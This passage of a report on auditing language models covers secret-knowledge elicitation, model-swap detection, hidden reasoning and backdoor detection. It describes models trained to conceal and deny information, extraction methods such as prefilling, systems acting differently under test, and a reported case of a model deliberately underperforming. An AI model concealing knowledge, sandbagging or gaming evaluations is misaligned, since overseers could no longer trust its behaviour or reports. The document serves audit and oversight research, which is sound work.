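Suppose 72 valid answers contain 48 different theorems, of which 30 came up once, 12 twice and 6 three times. In its simplest form, the estimate for another 72 answers is 30 − 12 + 6 = 24 new theorems. So many theorems coming up only once suggests that the sample missed many others by chance. KnowSum extrapolates much further, to 100 times as many answers. The simple formula would then multiply the second count by 10,000 and the third by a million, so small random variations in the counts would dominate the result. Li and colleagues use a smoothed version that gives the later counts less weight.

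They sent up to 30,000 requests per topic to each of nine models at temperature 1. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Theorems observed | Theorems estimated | Diseases observed | Diseases estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
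| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

The estimates can change which model ranks higher. GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of what they know, but only 14 of their 36 figures for theorems and diseases fall within that range.

There are stronger reasons to be cautious about KnowSum's estimates. Its estimate of about 200 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a sixth of its estimate for a model with 3 billion parameters, is hard to believe. More likely, Claude kept listing the same famous theorems. Some of the estimates also contradict each other. For DeepSeek-V3, KnowSum gives 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, which include theorems. A model can also name a theorem without being able to state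 it.

So KnowSum estimates roughly how many items a model would eventually produce in response to one fixed request, not how much the model knows. The estimate still helps an auditor see that a list of observed answers is incomplete, and roughly by how much. To measure knowledge of theorems, it would be better to draw theorem names at random from a reference work, ask the model to state each one, and estimate an ordinary error rate.

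### Ignorance or withholding?

When a model replies that it doesn't know, the auditor sees the same text whether the answer is missing or the model's training has taught it to keep the answer back. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created a test in which the truth is known. They trained open models to use a piece of information in their replies but deny having it, in three settings:

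- In Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- In the side-constraint setting, the prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a simple text encoding. The model follows the instruction but won't disclose it.
- In the gender setting, the model's advice assumes that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), although it denies knowing the user's gender.

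A smaller language model served as the auditor. Given the type of secret to look for, it had to guess the secret, first from the audited model's reply alone and then with help from various methods.

The best text-only method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the auditor instead starts the user's next message and has the model complete it, on the theory that training to keep secrets applies mainly to the assistant's side of a conversation.

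Among the methods that use activations, the logit lens converts a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities as if the state came from the last layer, and sparse autoencoders break a hidden state down into features that people can interpret. The table gives the results for prompts with a direct request for the secret.

| Setting | Model | Text-only methods | Activation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
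| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| Side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | Over 90% success with prefilling | Better than the reply alone, but worse than prefilling |
| User's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Over 90% success with prefilling | Better than the reply alone, but worse than prefilling |

Activation access was less useful here than one might expect. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its hidden states. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret to write its reply, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same methods gave almost no help on the original models, which had not had the secret training, so they were detecting an effect of that training. In Taboo, prefilling worked notably better when the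 auditor also asked for the word in another language, because the training had mainly suppressed the English word.

These results are encouraging for an outsider, with some qualifications. Completing the user's message is not a standard API feature, and prefilling the reply works only where the provider allows it. The models learned their secrets in one short round of training, and secrets that emerge in longer training may be harder to extract. The auditor also knew that a secret existed. A model without a secret would still have to write something after "My secret is:", and a guess at the user's gender is right half the time. On a real model, an auditor should therefore accept an extracted answer only if it can be checked or stays the same across many different attempts.

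An extracted answer that passes that check shows that the model's denial was false. The model may still have the information even if every attempt to extract it fails, as most did in Taboo.

### Which model is answering?

An audit describes a deployed model only as it was when tested. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out that silent updates by the provider can make a finding impossible to reproduce, and they list proof of the model version as an unsolved problem. For now, an auditor with text-only access can save the prompts, replies, times and version names, but can't verify that the same name referred to the same model throughout.

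A provider may also knowingly serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that switch to a cheaper or compressed model for only some requests, which hides the change among genuine replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for this. The test measures how improbable each reply is under the advertised model, then adjusts a single temperature for the whole batch, because honest providers use different settings that shift all the replies together. If too many replies are still improbable after the adjustment, another model probably wrote them. The test needs the advertised model's token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models that other companies host, but it can't check a closed model if only the provider has a copy.

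An auditor can test any model for changes by asking it the same questions again later. Suppose the 500 questions produce 40 errors in March and 55 in June. If these were two separate random samples, the difference of 3 points would be within the 3.6-point margin of error. With the same questions both times, the auditor can look only at those whose marks changed. If 25 went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, an imbalance this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Regular checks need a stricter threshold, though, because twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

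### Prompts, filters and reasoning behind the API

There is usually software between the auditor and the model that the auditor can't detect from the request or the reply. Phan and Nguyen asked GPT-5.5, through a company that resells access, what day it was. It gave the right date in all seven attempts, although they hadn't supplied it, so some of this software must have added it. Such additions can change results substantially. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, comes with a template that inserts today's date into every conversation. It named the new Vietnamese province in 55% of plain questions with the date and 9% without it. Even adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" changed individual results by as much as 45 points.

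Filters also change what the auditor measures. Artificial Analysis notes that some providers' APIs block certain questions, which may lower a model's score, though it considers the effect immaterial. Its results pages also list Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback" and Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 fallback", which suggests that another model handles some requests. If so, the score measures the whole service, which is what customers use, but is less informative about what any one model has learned.

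A model may still reason after the auditor has turned reasoning off. Phan and Nguyen disabled it for 20 models from the same reseller, and at least eight of them, including GPT-6, still reasoned on 79% to 100% of questions. They detected this by comparing the number of output tokens billed with the length of the visible answer. Reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 20% to 94% when the question included a date, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 51% to 9% when there was no date, mostly because Sonnet began to name both provinces, the old one first.

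An auditor can reduce these problems by checking whether each endpoint adds a date, recording token counts, and reporting whether the model reasoned. Testing the product people use, with its own system prompt, is also better than testing the bare API.

### Known questions and special treatment

A developer may train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. The model's error rate on those questions is then a poor guide to its error rate on others. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had also given more weight to private test sets in its index of general ability, to prevent gaming.

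So far there is no sign that the public questions of version 1.1 inflate scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. But Artificial Analysis made this comparison when it launched the version in October 2026, so the models had little chance to train on the questions. Repeating it with models released in 2027 would be more informative. Running the test also sends every private question to the provider, which makes the questions less private.

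Fresh questions are a more lasting remedy. Templates and an official table can produce them in large numbers. Phan and Nguyen's ward-level questions cover 1,708 of Vietnam's 10,035 old wards, which leaves more than 8,000 for later tests. News events supply new questions every month, but these test only recent knowledge.

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites them as a warning about AI benchmarks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that a dishonest provider could recognize benchmark questions and send them to a better model, though it analyzes this as a possible attack and doesn't report a provider doing it. Models may also underperform deliberately. Cywiński and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 did so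 in an evaluation with a fictional scenario.

The best protection against special treatment of the test is to make it hard to tell apart from ordinary use. An auditor can take questions from real customers, keep their spelling and context, and send them a few at a time from ordinary accounts. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and argue for treating an audit as continuous monitoring, with a statistical estimate of the risk that the system violates a stated requirement. If the error rate in a random sample of real conversations is well above the rate in the test, the test was unrepresentative in some way. Customers may simply ask harder questions, so the auditor should put the same customer questions through the test setup before suspecting special treatment.

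## What further access would let auditors learn more?

An auditor who can only send prompts can measure how often a model is wrong, but can rarely show that the model hasn't learned something. More access could help show this. It could also make the measured error rate more trustworthy, because the auditor would no longer have to guess which model answered or what the software around it added. Auditors disagree about how much access they need.

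### The dispute over text-only audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues list five weaknesses of audits that rely only on queries. A professional auditor of algorithms disputed all five in the 2024 mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine*.

**Coverage.** A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so Casper and colleagues argue that auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss unusual failures. In reply, mathbabe says auditors can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people, so they needn't guess. This is right for measuring an error rate, because a random sample of real questions gives an estimate with a known margin of error, however many other questions exist. But mathbabe gets this data from the companies, or from regulators that insist on it, and someone with an ordinary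 API account has no such records. The post therefore defends auditing without the weights, which is an easier case to make than auditing without the company's cooperation.

Access to a system's separate components would let auditors test the model apart from its filters, which they can't do with queries alone. mathbabe accepts this limit but says that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is enough to measure a product's error rate, but not to support a claim about what a model has learned, since a search tool, a system prompt or a second model could have supplied the answer.

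**Misleading results.** A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. mathbabe accepts this if the system consistently passes a battery of such tests. The same reasoning applies to calibration. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the questions that matter, a user can rely on that confidence regardless of how the model produces it. But Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can change the model's behavior on the test cases alone, and the mathbabe post doesn't address this problem.

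Both sides distrust explanations that auditors get by querying a system. An auditor estimating uncertainty should therefore check whether a model's confidence predicts its errors, and give little weight to the model's explanation of why it is confident.

Querying a model gives auditors little help in fixing its faults. mathbabe responds that an auditor who is also paid for repairs has a conflict of interest. In any case, repairs don't matter for measurement.

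For measuring error rates and calibration, then, mathbabe's argument is more convincing. Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about missing knowledge. They point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Random sampling is one such assumption, and it supports a claim about an average but not about every possible prompt.

They suggest that internals could supply evidence that something is absent from a model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the hidden states whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's views. The same reasoning could apply to facts. A failed probe is better evidence than failed prompts alone, but it isn't proof, because it shows only that this kind of probe, at this layer,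 with this much training data, found nothing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access than that.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

Researchers can test what an auditor can learn from queries by planting flaws in a model and checking whether the auditor finds them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on patients from a large trial to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before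 treatment.

The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It could only send a model data on made-up patients and see the predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many false or trivial problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of these failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

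Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of only two models, both neural networks. Neither had planted flaws, so the study tests whether weights help to describe a model, not whether they help to find flaws. The formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote to imitate the networks reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), likewise found that language models with a calculation tool did as well without seeing the weights, on networks with up to 38,401 weights.

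These results transfer only partly to audits of language models, for four reasons.

- *The inputs are simple.* Each patient is a list of 25 numbers with known meanings. A language model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has more than 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens.
- *The outputs are exact.* The tool returned each prediction as a precise number, which is closer to probability access than to text. An auditor of a chatbot gets one random sample at a time.
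- *The networks are tiny.* The largest that Liu and Yang considered has fewer than 2,000 weights, so a few thousand predictions can pin down most of what it computes. Nobody can do this for a model with billions.
- *The auditor knew what to look for.* The prompt named the three kinds of problem, and the planted flaws were large.

The high rate of false alarms probably transfers, so if an auditor uses a language model to search for gaps in another model's knowledge, a program or a person should recheck every reported gap with new queries.

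*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a method for finding language models that someone has secretly trained to insert biased content when doing one particular task, such as writing a short verse. The method compares a fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model on a list of tasks, and shortlists the three tasks where they differ most. It then searches for text that keeps recurring in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. The five highest probabilities at each position were enough to make the shortlist, and hidden states did no better.

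Sun and colleagues call this black-box auditing, but in this report's terms it needs probability access to both the audited model and the original. It detects a change in behavior, which is easier than detecting whether an answer is true. Still, this is another case where token probabilities captured what researchers had hoped to find in the hidden states.

### What auditors get in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. It defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

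Evaluators who test a model before its release usually have little time and work from the model's text output, sometimes with its chain of reasoning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run an existing set of questions, but hardly enough to write new ones, check the marking and repeat failed runs.

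METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had the widest access on public record. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026, Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

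A review from October shows why unpublished evidence matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would have formed too favorable a view and could not have corrected it by querying Claude.

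Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still require redactions in a few categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. The architecture redactions could affect published work on probes, because a full description of a probe includes the layer it reads and the length of the hidden state.

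Redactions can still be extensive. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how fast its models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers then at least know when they can't check a conclusion for themselves.

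This work concerns the risks that models pose and was not meant to measure how well Claude's confidence matches its accuracy. An auditor with similar access who is testing a model's knowledge could start with something simpler than activations, such as the company's unpublished error rates and calibration tests.

### What the law can require

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a provider's documents don't settle whether the provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts, request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. The wording seems broad enough to cover activations, though it doesn't name them. But only the Commission can use this power, so a hospital or university that wants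 to audit a model gets no access from it. The Commission would also have to link a study of calibration to compliance or systemic risk.

Companies that sign the code of practice agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest lets evaluators query the model but gives them minimal information about it. The middle level adds partial access to internals, such as logprobs, for releases with a large jump in capabilities. The highest gives full access to activations and comprehensive information about the model, for example when the decision to release it depends on the results.

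The United States has no comparable law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. For now, American companies' commitments are voluntary. In one that Anthropic mentions, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

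### Options between text and weights

A provider doesn't have to choose between plain text and handing over the weights.

| Access | What an auditor could learn | Main cost or risk to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model versions | Whether a result can be repeated, and whether a later change is real | Computers and staff to keep old versions running |
| Adjustable sampling | The greedy answer, and rare answers at high temperature | Supporting settings that reasoning models may handle badly |
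| Logprobs | The probability of an answer, or of "True", from one request | Clues to the model's architecture, and help for imitators |
| A score from a provider-run probe | Whether hidden states warn of errors that the outputs miss | Training and running the probe, with little exposure of the model |
| Supervised access to activations | The same, with probes of the auditor's own design at any layer | Secure premises or software, staff time, and some risk of leaks |
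| Supervised searches of the training data | Whether a fact was there to be learned | Exposure of valuable data and of how the company selects it |

Access to fixed model versions would probably give auditors the most benefit for the effort involved. It makes every other measurement more useful because auditors can repeat it on the same model, though it doesn't reveal anything new about what the model knows. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access lets outsiders replicate results and makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

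Adjustable sampling and logprobs come next, and companies used to offer both widely. A provider could limit the risk that logprobs expose details of the model by returning them only to approved auditors, and only for the tokens of the answer. For reasoning models, auditors would also need the unedited reasoning, because the probability of the final answer is often close to one after a long chain of reasoning.

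Searching the training data would most directly help auditors check that a model hasn't learned a fact, which is the claim that queries support worst. If the fact appears nowhere in the data and can't be inferred from what does appear, the model can't have learned it. But a search can miss a paraphrase or a translation, and finding the fact doesn't prove that the model learned it.

Auditors could be given supervised access to activations in several ways. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the company's servers. They also describe auditors working in secure rooms at the company, and compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. In a third arrangement, auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the company runs them on the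 real one.

A company can give auditors useful access while releasing little data. A probe usually needs only one layer's hidden state at one token of the answer. If that hidden state has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, it takes up 8 kilobytes, or 14 megabytes for 1,750 questions. Releasing the hidden states from all layers of a 32-layer model at every token would take roughly 520 megabytes for a single 2,000-token reply. Releasing some internal quantities also makes the weights easier to reconstruct than releasing others, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

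### A probe that the provider runs

A provider can also run the probe itself. It trains the probe on its own model and returns a score with each answer to the auditor's questions, so no hidden states leave the company. The auditor can then add the score to a classifier trained on the outputs, as Li, Ma and Wang did with small open models, and measure how much a frontier model's hidden states add to what an outsider can learn from the outputs.

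One score per answer reveals very little about the model, since it compresses the thousands of numbers in a hidden state into one. Auditors could learn more if they could submit their own probes. An auditor can convert a logistic probe's score back into a weighted sum of the hidden state, so one who knew the weights of 4,096 different probes could in principle solve for all 4,096 numbers in that state. A provider can prevent this by limiting the number of probes and rounding the scores.

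The auditor has to take more on trust than with direct access, and should check at least three things.

A probe reproduces any bias in its training labels, such as a tendency to mark long answers wrong, and still looks accurate if the same marker labels the test answers. The auditor should ask who or what marked the training answers, and how that marker handled refusals and partly correct answers. The auditor should also mark a random sample by hand and use their own marks for the final test.

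The provider should finalize the probe before it sees the test questions, and it shouldn't learn which answers were marked correct until it has returned the probe's scores. Otherwise it could try many probes and report the best. Suppose a provider tests 20 unrelated probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.5 (no better than chance), on 250 right and 250 wrong answers. The best will score about 0.55 on average, and that gain of 0.05 is as large as some of those reported for hidden states. The provider can commit to one probe by publishing the hash of its file, a short code that changes if the file does. The test questions should also cover subjects and formats that weren't in the probe's training data, and the auditor should report consistent errors separately.

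The provider might, deliberately or by accident, run the probe on a different version of the model from the one its customers use. The auditor can send the same questions to the public product and compare the answers, but two versions may answer so similarly that 500 questions won't distinguish them. Ideally, the public API would return the score with each ordinary reply. Even then, the auditor would have to trust the provider that the score came from the model that wrote the answer. On-site inspectors could compare a hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers with a hash of the weights of the model the probe runs on.

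A score can also predict errors very well without coming from hidden states. A provider could have a stronger model with web search check each answer and return that model's verdict as the score. This would suit a customer who wants a warning about wrong answers, perhaps better than a probe would, but it would be useless to an auditor who wants to know what the deployed model has learned. The auditor couldn't tell from the scores alone how they were produced, and would need to inspect or run the code that computes them.
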